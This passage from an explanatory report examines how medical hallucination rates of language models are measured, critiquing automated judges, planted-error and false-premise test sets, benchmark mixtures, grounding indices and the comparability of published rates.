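Each step can create a hallucination or hide one. Splitting can introduce errors, as FActScore's prompt did. VeriFact extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye from one summary's list of tests and results. Splitting can also hide errors. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) found in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* that their prompts often failed to separate facts fully, which led to undercounting.

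If the search misses the evidence for a true claim, the claim looks unsupported. Suppose a summary has 100 claims, two of them false, and the search misses the evidence for 5% of the true ones. The judge will then report about seven hallucinations instead of two. In VeriFact, the number of retrieved facts affected agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts per claim, the most the hardware allowed.

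Retrieval can also hide an error. If a summary lists a drug that the patient stopped last week, and the search returns an old prescription but not the order to stop, the claim looks supported. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including outdated text copied from an earlier note.

An automated judge's verdict depends on how strict its prompt is, as the two judges in Augnito's study showed. The judge for ChatEHR is strict. Shah and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 200 passages from the record for each piece of a summary and told it to reject facts that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge. Under their prompt for sorting errors, changing a diagnosis from "probable" to "definite" counted as an inaccuracy, not a hallucination.

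### VeriFact against clinicians

Chung and colleagues randomly selected 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient's record had at least ten notes written before the final discharge summary. The researchers used two accounts of each patient's last hospital stay, one written by the patient's clinicians and one by Llama, which worked from the notes. They split every account into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, producing 13,290 statements in total.

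Three clinicians labelled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could search the same notes that VeriFact had. The majority label became the reference. All three clinicians chose different labels for 478 statements, which two more clinicians then reviewed, with a third to break ties. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final dataset of 13,070 statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The agreement figures here come from the earlier preprint.

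For summaries that Llama wrote, the results were:

| Unit | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact with the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | About 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | About 92% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues compare the first and last columns and suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But a majority label is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. The middle column estimates how often a single clinician would match the majority label. If all disagreements are two against one, a clinician disagrees with the majority half as often as with a colleague. By this estimate, VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims. The estimate somewhat favours the clinicians, because each helped to set the majority label. On the other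 hand, VeriFact's figures are the best from many configurations that the researchers tried on the same statements.

High overall agreement does not show that raters agree on rare errors, and the clinicians themselves rarely agreed on which claims were unsupported. Among atomic claims from Llama's summaries that at least one clinician labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When three clinicians split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees (33%), so all three can seldom have chosen that label. A hallucination rate depends on these claims, and for many of them one changed vote would have changed the "correct" answer.

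VeriFact did worse on the accounts written by clinicians, agreeing with the reference about 79% of the time even with the two negative labels merged. The clinicians had also used ward notes and bedside conversations that MIMIC-III doesn't contain, which left many of their statements without support in the available record. The same problem could arise whenever a doctor corrects an LLM's draft with something the patient has just said.

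### A hand check of the judge's flags

Researchers at Duke University checked a similar judge by hand. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested Scout, a tool that searches patients' records and answers clinicians' questions with citations. A modified version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, found 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies in 70 outputs. The researchers then reviewed every claim in the outputs for five patients:

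| Judge's verdict | Supported on review | Unsupported on review |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 11 | 6 |

The judge counted 17 of 187 claims as errors (9.1%), but the reviewers counted 6 (3.2%). Two of those six were true statements without a proper citation, and leaving them out would lower the reviewers' rate to 2.1%.

Some of the false alarms were retrieval misses, in which the judge overlooked evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others, the judge rejected a correct statement because Scout had combined and reworded several facts, or flagged missing information that the question hadn't asked for. The real errors included outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

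The judge caught all six errors, but with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The five outputs were also not typical, since they contained a third of the flags in all 70. ChatEHR's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary come from another adaptation of VeriFact and may also include false alarms. That judge uses a different model, so the Duke results can't show how many.

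### HalluCXR: keywords and a model judge

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models that interpret images on 856 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they asked every model for a description, a yes-or-no answer about one finding and a list of possible diagnoses, which gave 15,408 responses. The main reference was a list of up to 12 abnormalities per X-ray, which software had extracted from the radiologist's report.

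Their first detector searches each response for the names of these abnormalities, accounts for negations such as "no evidence of", and compares the result with the list. It found errors in 61.9% to 82.3% of responses, depending on the model. This "hallucination rate" includes omissions, because a response also fails if it misses an abnormality on the list.

The second detector is a Gemini model that also reads the radiologist's report and grades each error from 1 to 3, where 3 means clinically dangerous. Between 36.4% and 80.2% of responses contained at least one such error. GPT-5.1's figure of 46.8% comes from the keyword detector instead, because Wang and Li used GPT-5.1 as a second judge and didn't want it to grade its own responses.

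For LLaVA-NeXT, the judge found severe errors in 74.7% of responses, while the keyword detector found errors of any kind in only 67.1%, even though severe errors should be a subset of all errors. Keywords can't detect faulty reasoning or many other errors, which explains some of the difference. The gap is harder to explain for BiomedCLIP on normal X-rays, where the judge found severe errors in 32.8% of responses and the keyword detector found errors in 7.6%. BiomedCLIP only names abnormalities from a fixed list, so its responses contain little reasoning to get wrong. The judge may have found problems in the radiologist's report that the list didn't cover, or it may have raised many false alarms.

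#### Why BiomedCLIP did well

BiomedCLIP had the lowest rate by both measures. It measures how closely an X-ray matches each abnormality on the list and reports those above a threshold, rather than writing free text. Its descriptions averaged 128 characters, compared with 2,084 for GPT-5.1, so it had few chances to invent details. Omissions, such as missed abnormalities, made up 58% of its errors.

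Normal X-rays, which made up 18% of the test set, favour such a model because they contain no abnormalities for it to omit. Excluding them raises BiomedCLIP's keyword rate from 61.9% to about 74%, compared with about 67% for both Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT. BiomedCLIP's first place by this measure therefore depends on the normal X-rays.

#### What the human check covered

The two authors, who have training in clinical informatics, labelled 250 responses and settled their disagreements by discussion. The keyword detector agreed well with them, with a kappa of 0.87. For the judge, they compared 210 responses:

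| | Authors found an error | Authors found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found an error | 171 | 34 |
| Judge found no error | 1 | 4 |

Wang and Li report an F1 score of 0.907 for the judge, but a judge that flagged all 210 responses would have scored 0.901. The real judge came close to doing so, flagging 34 of the 38 responses in which the authors had found no error, a specificity of 11%. Wang and Li attribute its low kappa of 0.15 to the high share of responses with errors. High prevalence does lower kappa, but it doesn't explain why the judge was wrong about nearly all the error-free responses.

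The severity check is also weaker than it looks. In a sample of 175, the judge's grade was within one point of the human grade 97.1% of the time, but on a three-point scale, two grades fail this test only if one is 1 and the other is 3. The published rates depend on the boundary between 2 and 3, and the test doesn't measure agreement there.

The two judges, Gemini and GPT-5.1, agreed 97.4% of the time on whether each of 2,158 responses contained any error. This doesn't show that they were right, because two judges that flag nearly everything will agree even if both are wrong. They agreed on which errors were severe only 76.1% of the time. The severe-error rates are therefore better evidence that the models make many serious mistakes than of how often they make them.

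### Planted errors and natural ones

Natural hallucinations can be rare, so researchers often plant errors to test judges. BN and colleagues at Amazon examined whether judges that do well on planted errors also do well on natural ones.

The researchers started with conversations and clinical notes from ACI-Bench. A language model picked facts from each note and rewrote the conversation without them, but left the note unchanged. If the note mentioned knee pain and the edited conversation didn't, the knee pain became a hallucination. Medical scribes checked the 570 edited conversations and corrected 428 lines. To collect naturally occurring errors, the researchers had four models summarise conversations. Clinical experts then labelled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error. The first three labels counted as errors.

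The researchers then measured the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Detector | Deleted facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, a general method that extracts claims and tests whether the source implies them | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One prompt asking an LLM to count errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
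| One prompt asking an LLM to list errors | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| LLM compares facts extracted from both texts | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| LLM compares extracted facts with the full conversation | 0.22 | 0.16 |

FENICE was the best detector of deleted facts but nearly useless on natural errors. Asking an LLM to list errors worked better on natural errors than on deleted facts. Deleting every mention of a fact leaves nothing to support it, whereas a natural error may slightly change something the patient did say. The method that compared two lists of facts did best overall. Giving the LLM the full conversation made that method worse, which surprised the researchers.

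The best correlation with natural errors, 0.37 for a variant of the list comparison, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in their number. Even a high correlation wouldn't guarantee a correct rate, because a detector that always reported three times the true number of errors would have a perfect correlation.

The judge in *CuraView* organises a patient's record as a network of linked diagnoses, drugs and test results, then grades each sentence of a discharge summary from E1 (strong support) to E4 (contradiction). On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it graded as contradictions were contradictions. But a language model had planted the errors, for example by changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. The same model also supplied training examples for the judge, so the judge may have learned patterns specific to that model's errors.

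Planted errors are also usually much more common than natural ones. If 30% of the test sentences contained a contradiction, the published figures would imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 12% of the other sentences. In notes where only 1.5% of sentences contain an error, the same judge would flag about 13% of sentences, and nine out of ten of those flags would be false.

### Judges from the same model family

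A judge may grade text from its own model family more leniently, perhaps because the style resembles its own or because both models learned the same errors. In VeriFact's preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. In HalluCXR, Gemini graded five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which had the second-lowest rate of severe errors. Wang and Li list same-family bias as a possible limitation. Neither VeriFact nor HalluCXR shows that the bias exists, because a low rate may reflect a better model.

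Researchers need several judges and human labels for the same text to separate the two explanations. Suppose clinicians find errors in 5% of claims from both model A and model B. If A's judge flags 4% of A's claims and 6% of B's, and B's judge does the reverse, each favours its own family. The final VeriFact dataset allows part of this test because it includes verdicts from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models on the same statements. Researchers can check whether Llama accepts more of the false claims in Llama's summaries than judges from other families do. However, the DeepSeek judges are hybrids built on Llama, so they are not fully independent of it.

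### Validating a judge

Clinicians need to check an automated judge on natural outputs from the system under study before its hallucination rate can be compared with a clinician's. They must use the same reference, unit and definition of a hallucination as the judge. A fair comparison would also test the judge and each clinician against labels from other clinicians.

The check has to include claims that the judge accepted. Reviewing only the flagged claims shows how many flags are false, but not how many errors the judge missed. Researchers should then report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. An F1 score or percentage agreement isn't enough, because the correction for imperfect raters needs both sensitivity and specificity.

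Rare errors make this expensive. If 1.5% of claims are wrong, finding 100 errors takes a random sample of about 6,700 claims. With three clinicians per claim, working at the speed of those in the VeriFact study, that would take about 800 hours. A cheaper method is to sample flagged and accepted claims separately. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 claims:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in total |
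|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Accepted | 9,700 | 500 | 2 | 39 |

The estimated rate is 159 in 10,000, or 1.6%, about half the judge's 3.0%. It depends heavily on the two errors among the accepted claims. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among accepted claims runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the overall rate could be from 1.2% to 2.6%, before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged claims. Checking more of the accepted claims would narrow the range most.

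A validation also applies only to the version of the judge that the clinicians checked. Changing the model, the prompt or the type of record can change both kinds of error. Gao and colleagues plan to keep adding clinician-reviewed outputs to a reference set and to calibrate their judge against it.

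## How the choice of test set moves the rate

Even with the same reference, unit and judge, a model's hallucination rate depends on the cases it receives. A ten-minute consultation gives a model less to get wrong than ten years of hospital notes, and a question about a disease that doesn't exist practically invites an error. Medical studies draw their cases from six main kinds of test set:

| Test set | What it samples | Example |
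|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations | Staged conversations between doctors and people playing patients | The PriMock transcripts that Asgari and colleagues used |
| Real records | Past patients' notes, selected by researchers | The MIMIC-III records that Chung and colleagues used |
| Live use | Requests that clinicians make during their work | The ChatEHR summaries that Shah and colleagues analysed |
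| Textbook questions | Facts from a passage that a checker can look up | The benchmark from Colelough and colleagues |
| Exam-style items | Questions with a fixed correct option | MedQA, with more than 60,000 exam questions |
| Items built to provoke errors | Weak points that researchers chose in advance | The orthodontics questions with an invented detail from Allaf and Ozcan |

Only studies of live use sample the requests that clinicians actually make, and they usually cover the users of a single hospital or tool. Exam-style questions are the least suited to measuring a hallucination rate, because a model that picks the wrong option hasn't written anything that a checker could call unsupported. Colelough and colleagues also warn that exam questions, or passages close to them, may be in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization.

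### The mixture formula

Many test sets combine several kinds of item. The overall rate is then a weighted average:

overall rate = sum, over all item types, of (share of items of that type × rate for that type)

Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit reports enough detail to fill in every term. The table uses the clinical tier, which covers errors that could change a patient's treatment.

| Type of question | Share of items | Responses in the clinical tier | Rate | Share × rate |
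|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented detail | 55% | 5 of 275 | 1.8% | 1.0 points |
| Invented detail inside a realistic question | 25% | 31 of 125 | 24.8% | 6.2 points |
| Question about an invented thing | 20% | 29 of 100 | 29.0% | 5.8 points |
| All questions | 100% | 65 of 500 | 13.0% | 13.0 points |

The two question types that contain an invented detail are false-premise items, and together they had a hallucination rate of 26.7% (60 of 225). They made up 45% of the questions but accounted for 12 of the 13 percentage points in the overall rate.

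If only 5% of the audit's questions had contained an invented detail, this report calculates that the same rates would give an overall rate of about 3% (0.05 × 26.7% + 0.95 × 1.8%). With no change in the models, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if no question contained an invented detail, to 26.7%, if every question did.

The 3% is only a rough guide. The 1.8% rate for ordinary questions may be too low, because the audit counted invented protocols only in answers to questions that contained an invented detail. Any undercount affects the overall rate more as false-premise questions become rarer. If the true rate for ordinary questions were 4%, the overall rate would be about 5% when false-premise questions make up 5% of the total.

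The clinical rate also depends on the kind of false premise. Among questions with an invented detail, it was 70% for measurements and biomechanics, 7% for materials and appliances, and zero for cases and landmark studies. Most of the inventions in the first group were concepts, protocols or equations, which belong to the clinical tier under the audit's rules. Those in the last group were citations, people or trials, which belong to a lower tier. A test set with 5% false premises could therefore have a clinical rate of about 5% or under 2%, depending on what the researchers invented.

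The five models also tended to produce clinical-tier hallucinations on the same questions. Allaf and Ozcan measured this with an intra-class correlation, which is 0 if responses to the same question are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if they are as alike as possible. It was 0.83 for the clinical tier and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. Adding more questions would therefore have improved their estimate of the clinical rate more than adding a sixth model.

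To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a hospital could weight the test set's rate for each type of question by that type's share of the hospital's own question log. Epidemiologists use the same method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. But it requires a separate rate for each type of question, and many studies publish only the overall rate.

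### Planting one invented detail

In August 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published an experiment in *Communications Medicine* that used only false-premise items. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to the models first without further guidance, then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate.

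The test used six models and 300 cases containing invented medical details. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One model described the non-existent Helkand disease as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea". Without a warning, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%.

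Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination*, a software vendor's summary of the research, reports an overall rate of 65.9% without the warning and 44.2% with it. The warning therefore removed about a third of the errors, although one of the senior researchers told Mount Sinai that it cut them "nearly in half". Changing the temperature did not help.

Researchers using this design know that the planted detail is false because they invented it, so they don't have to search the literature or ask a panel of experts. The resulting rate is only the share of responses that repeated or elaborated on that detail. A response that correctly rejected "serum neurostatin" but recommended the wrong dose of a real drug would not count toward this rate.

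Every item in this experiment had a false premise, so the share of such items in the mixture formula was 100%. If one real question in a hundred contained an invented term and models accepted 66% of them, such questions would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate. The experiment didn't measure how often real questions contain false details. Doctors and patients misremember drug names and copy mistakes from old notes, but they rarely ask about a disease invented for a test.

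The effect of the warning is also harder to judge without a control. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. In practice, such a model might tell a doctor that a rare but real disease doesn't exist. Adding cases with unusual but genuine terms would show how often the warning causes this error.

#### The same test on GPT-5

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, again inserting one invented detail into otherwise standard cases, as part of a larger study of bias in emergency care. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. According to Respan, the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

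A mitigation prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 65% to 7.67%. That drop of 57 percentage points is nearly five times the 12-point gap between the two models. The warning in the first experiment had lowered the average for six models by only 22 points. GPT-5 may follow such instructions better than the earlier models, or the wording of the prompt may have been more effective.

The ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-4o could therefore depend on the prompt. GPT-4o did better when the prompt had no warning, which is how the 65% and 53% rates were measured. A hospital that always includes a warning would need to compare the two models with that warning in place.

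#### False advice in discharge notes

A later study from the same group, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used false claims that a model might plausibly encounter. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of material:

- real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database, each with one false recommendation added
- common health myths from the discussion site Reddit
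- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and checked

The researchers presented each case in several versions, with wording that ranged from neutral to emotional or leading. In one discharge note, they wrote that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

Mount Sinai reports that the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while a commentary reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models, and reports that false claims in discharge notes misled the models more often than those in social media posts. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM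 Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

The researchers attribute the difference between notes and posts to style, arguing that models tend to trust confident medical language. This is plausible, but the false claims also differed. The myths from Reddit were common, so the models had probably seen corrections of them in training. The researchers added the false advice to the discharge notes, so few websites are likely to have refuted it. To isolate the effect of style, a study would have to put the same false claim into both a discharge note and a social media post.

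The task also affects whether repeating the false advice counts as a hallucination. A summary of the discharge note that includes the advice about cold milk is faithful to its source, but an answer that calls the advice safe contradicts medical knowledge.

### Traps in conversations and case reports

An invented term is only one way to provoke an error. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 14 kinds of trap, including contradictions, outdated guidelines and unsafe advice. Its benchmark has 4,695 test cases, some based on medical conversations and others on published case reports. Hallucination rates across six models ranged from 29.1% to 59.0%.

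For the conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote existing dialogues to make an error more likely. In one original dialogue, a user has severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant says to call emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant attributes the symptoms to stress and suggests rest, and the user then asks for the best way to rest. The model being tested has to contradict the earlier advice, which the conversation presents as the model's own.

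Gemini wrote misleading questions about the unaltered case reports. One report describes a man with blood in his urine and a history of cancer. The question asks for the tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist, and how it should guide treatment.

Gemini also wrote a list of criteria for each case, 20,288 in all, and a panel of 60 physicians reviewed the cases and criteria. DeepSeek-R1 then judged the responses:

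hallucination rate = criteria that the responses failed ÷ all criteria

This measure is broader than its name suggests. The "CRHI" question has three criteria: the model must not accept the index, must not invent values or uses for it, and must discuss kidney function. A response that rejects the index but doesn't mention the kidneys fails one of the three, so it has a hallucination rate of 33% even if it makes no unsupported statements and its only error is what this report calls an omission.

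The two parts of the benchmark also gave different rankings. The table shows how the overall rate depends on each part's share of the criteria. The published totals imply that conversations account for about 30%. The last column and the figures marked "about" are this report's calculations.

| Model | Conversations | Case reports | Published mix (about 30% conversations) | Reversed mix (70% conversations) |
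|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% | 70% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% | 55% |

Qwen has the highest hallucination rate in the published mix of case reports and conversations, but Llama's would be far higher if the two shares were reversed. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 would also swap ranks. Claude has the lowest rate in both mixes, though Gemini's was slightly lower on the case reports alone. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' messages should therefore use the conversation results rather than the total.

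Gemini also wrote the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 also judged every model's answers, including its own. Either role could have affected that model's score, although neither model came first overall. The benchmark has no matching set of cases without traps, so the results don't show how much of each rate the traps caused.

### Textbook questions with a source for every item

The textbook benchmark is closer to an ordinary test of knowledge. Colelough and colleagues, at the US National Library of Medicine, gave Llama 70B paragraphs from public-domain medical textbooks. For each paragraph, the model wrote a question and its answer in one of seven formats. Medically trained annotators then compared each pair with its source paragraph. Of 5,543 question–answer pairs, 1,090 (19.7%) met the definition of a hallucination.

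Llama was given the correct information, and the pairs involved no trick questions or false premises, yet 19.7% of them failed. The rate is high partly because the definition of hallucination is broad, including irrelevant content and failure to follow instructions. Annotators could dispute a pair for a factual error or leave feedback on it, and both seem to count towards the 19.7%. Disputes alone affected 461 pairs, or 8.3%.

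Question format also made a large difference. The percentages below are this report's calculations from the published counts of disputes and feedback. These counts total 1,102, slightly more than the 1,090 hallucinations, probably because a few pairs received both.

| Format | Pairs | Disputes and feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 855 | 367 | 43% |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 289 | 32% |
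| Short answer | 448 | 59 | 13% |
| Short answer, inverse | 813 | 107 | 13% |
| True or false | 897 | 107 | 12% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 814 | 91 | 11% |
| Several steps, inverse | 812 | 82 | 10% |

Lists and multiple-choice questions made up less than a third of the pairs but received 60% of the disputes and feedback. Without them, the overall rate would have been about 12%. Some of these problems may have come from the researchers' software rather than from Llama's reading of the textbook. The software added more convincing wrong options to both formats, and if one of those options was actually right, the pair would be faulty.

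An inverse question asks for the exception, such as which tuberculosis drug is not safe for a patient with HIV. In a second experiment, a range of models answered the benchmark's questions, and inverse wording raised hallucination rates by at least about six percentage points. The table shows no such increase when Llama wrote the pairs itself. This makes sense if models have trouble noticing the "not" in questions they didn't write.

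The second experiment also found lower rates for larger models, from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. In the first experiment, the rate for the 70-billion-parameter model was more than twice as high, at 19.7%. The two rates come from the same textbooks but different tasks, and writing a question, a correct answer and several wrong options gives a model more chances to fail than answering a question does.

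### A hospital tool on real records

AI tools can make errors on real records even without traps. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, including Mount Sinai researchers, studied a summarising tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group and posted the results on the preprint server medRxiv in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the findings.

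The tool produced 706 summaries. The researchers used 30 to develop an automated detector and five to validate it, then ran it on the remaining 671. The detector split these summaries into 40,452 small, claim-like pieces of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations.

The headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading because 12% is the share of pieces of content that the detector flagged. Each summary contained about 60 pieces, so the detector flagged about seven per summary on average. The share of summaries with at least one flag must have been at least 12%, and was probably much higher.

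The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 pieces in the five validation summaries and disagreed on nine, or about 3%. If it disagreed at the same rate across all the summaries, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm and about 15% if every one was a missed hallucination. Five summaries are also a small sample for judging 671.

The result shows why a low rate on tidy transcripts may not carry over to hospital records, which contain notes by many people, copied passages and outdated information. It doesn't establish that the tool makes more errors than models in studies of mock consultations, because the unit and the checking method also differ. The tool used on average only 5.8% of the available notes, so a summary could be free of hallucinations and still leave out most of the patient's history.

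The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries before and after regeneration, and only 37.9% had the same meaning. When a test uses one summary per patient, the measured rate therefore depends on which output the tool happened to produce as well as on which patients were chosen. Running each case several times would show how much of the difference between two studies could be due to chance.

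### Detecting hallucinations is a different task

Some benchmarks named for hallucination measure how well a model recognises hallucinated answers, not how often it produces them. *MedHallu* contains 10,000 question–answer pairs based on PubMedQA, a set of research questions paired with abstracts of medical articles. Pandit, Xu and colleagues deliberately generated the hallucinated answers, and the model under test has to recognise them.

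Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* describes a test in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models. The model labels each answer as hallucinated or faithful, and its score is the percentage it labels correctly. If a model scores 95%, the remaining 5% isn't a hallucination rate, since it can include faithful answers that the model labeled as hallucinated.

Suppose a detection test contains 500 faithful and 500 hallucinated answers. A model that labels every answer hallucinated scores 50%, however accurate its own writing is. Another model might score 95% but still invent a dose when a doctor asks for one. The two skills may well be related, because a model that can recognise a false statement has some of the information it needs to avoid writing one, but MedHallu doesn't test whether the model uses that information when it writes.

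The page lists results for 13 models and marks the test as saturated, which normally means that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Such scores would help in choosing an automated judge, although the researchers produced the hallucinations on purpose. They are weak evidence that the same models rarely hallucinate in clinical notes.

### With and without the source

A test set also determines whether the model receives a source or must rely on what it learned in training. Researchers call an answer grounded if the model received the evidence and ungrounded if it didn't.

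Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, measured the effect on four small, fast models from OpenAI and Google. They used 119 cases of lung cancer and gave each model the same prompt twice, changing only the evidence. The index is the fraction of a model's ungrounded hallucination that disappears when it receives the evidence, which can be written as:

index = (rate without evidence − rate with evidence) ÷ rate without evidence

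The index is 0.90 if a model's rate falls from 60% to 6%, but 0.25 if the rate falls only to 45%, because the evidence made much less difference.

When given the evidence, the four models had similar shares of supported content, from 81.9% to 93.2%. Their index scores differed much more, from 0.336 to 0.984. Gonehal and colleagues argue that a grounded test alone can't show whether a model has read the evidence or would have written much the same text without it. A model that makes little use of the evidence could do well on typical patients but fail on one whose record contains something unusual.

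But a low index can have a harmless cause. GPT-5.4 mini had a low index because it often declined to answer without evidence, which left few hallucinations for the evidence to remove. To identify such cases, the researchers compared the meaning of each model's text with and without evidence. For GPT-5.4 mini, the overlap was only 3.2%, so it was not just repeating the answers it gave without evidence.

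Gonehal and colleagues also write that the index reverses the safety ranking from the grounded test, citing two Gemini models. On their figures, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in both conditions. With evidence, 93.2% of its content was supported, compared with 81.9% for the preview. Without evidence, it made unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases, compared with 91.5%. Any reversal must come from the index, which measures relative improvement and can favour a model that starts from a worse rate. A model whose rate fell from 90% to 9% would have an index of 0.90, while one whose rate fell from 40% to 6% would have an index of 0.85, even though the second model's rate is lower both before and after.

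A hospital would learn more from the two separate rates, because it could weight them by how often its own record search finds or misses the relevant notes. Suppose the search misses them for one request in ten. Model A hallucinates in 7% of responses with the notes and 65% without them, while model B does so in 9% and 20%. Model A looks better in a test that always supplies the notes, but in use its overall rate would be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 65%, or 12.8%, compared with 10.1% for model B.

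## Comparing published rates

Two published hallucination rates have usually been calculated differently in several ways. The table shows how eight studies calculated theirs. "All" in the severity column means that trivial and dangerous errors count equally in the rate.

| Study | Rate | Task and test set | Model and date | Reference | Unit | Omissions in the rate | Severity | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
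| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Notes from 25 mock consultations | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Transcript | Sentence | No | All; 44% of errors major | Two doctors, then a senior clinician |
| Hasnain and colleagues | 7% and 13% | 45 references on conjunctivitis | DeepSeek and ChatGPT, 2025 | PubMed and Google Scholar | Citation | No | All | The researchers |
| Bodanki and colleagues | 11.79% | Summaries of real hospital records | Hospital's built-in tool, 2026 | Patient's record | Claim-like piece of text | No | All | Automated detector |
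| Lu and colleagues | 29.1% to 59.0% | Conversations and case reports with traps | Six models, 2026 | Criteria reviewed by physicians | Criterion | Yes | All | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 36.5% | Diagnoses for 67 difficult cases | Seven models, 2025 | Case record | Response | No | All | Two groups of physicians, then two more |
| Wang and Li | 61.9% to 82.3% | Questions about 856 chest X-rays | Six models, 2026 | List of abnormalities from the radiologist's report | Response | Yes | All | Keyword software |
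| Allaf and Ozcan | 89.8% | 100 orthodontics questions, 45 with an invented detail | Five models, 2026 | PubMed, CrossRef and the known inventions | Response | No | All; 13.0% of responses in the clinical tier | Software and the two authors |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.73 per summary, or 2.33 with inaccuracies | Summaries that clinicians requested at work | ChatEHR, late 2025 | Patient's record | Errors per summary | No | All | Automated judge |

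No two rows match in every column. The lowest and highest percentages, 1.47% and 89.8%, come from studies that differ in every column except those for omissions and severity.

### Three pairs

#### Two studies of citations

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports a hallucination rate of 55.0% for 300 references on neurocritical care, which is intensive care for conditions such as strokes and brain haemorrhages. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 supplied the references. Hasnain and colleagues tested two chatbots and found 4 hallucinated references out of 45 in total, or 9%.

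The 55.0% includes every reference with any inaccuracy. Hasnain and colleagues' formula also covers inaccurate references, but they judged all four references they counted to be fake after searching for the titles. The neurocritical care study also reports that 85 of its 300 references (28.3%) matched no existing publication. Using that figure narrows the gap from sixfold to threefold.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 45 is only about 2% to 21%. But the studies asked about different subjects. Both tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek, though possibly in different versions, and only one included Grok-4. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models, the subject or the wording of the request caused the difference.

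Converting a rate from one unit to another is just as easy when a study gives both denominators. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, people reading brain scans sent an LLM search tool an average of 2.12 queries per case. The tool made 13 hallucinatory statements in 113 cases. The paper reports this as 11.5% of cases and 5.4% of queries.

#### Two hospital summarising tools

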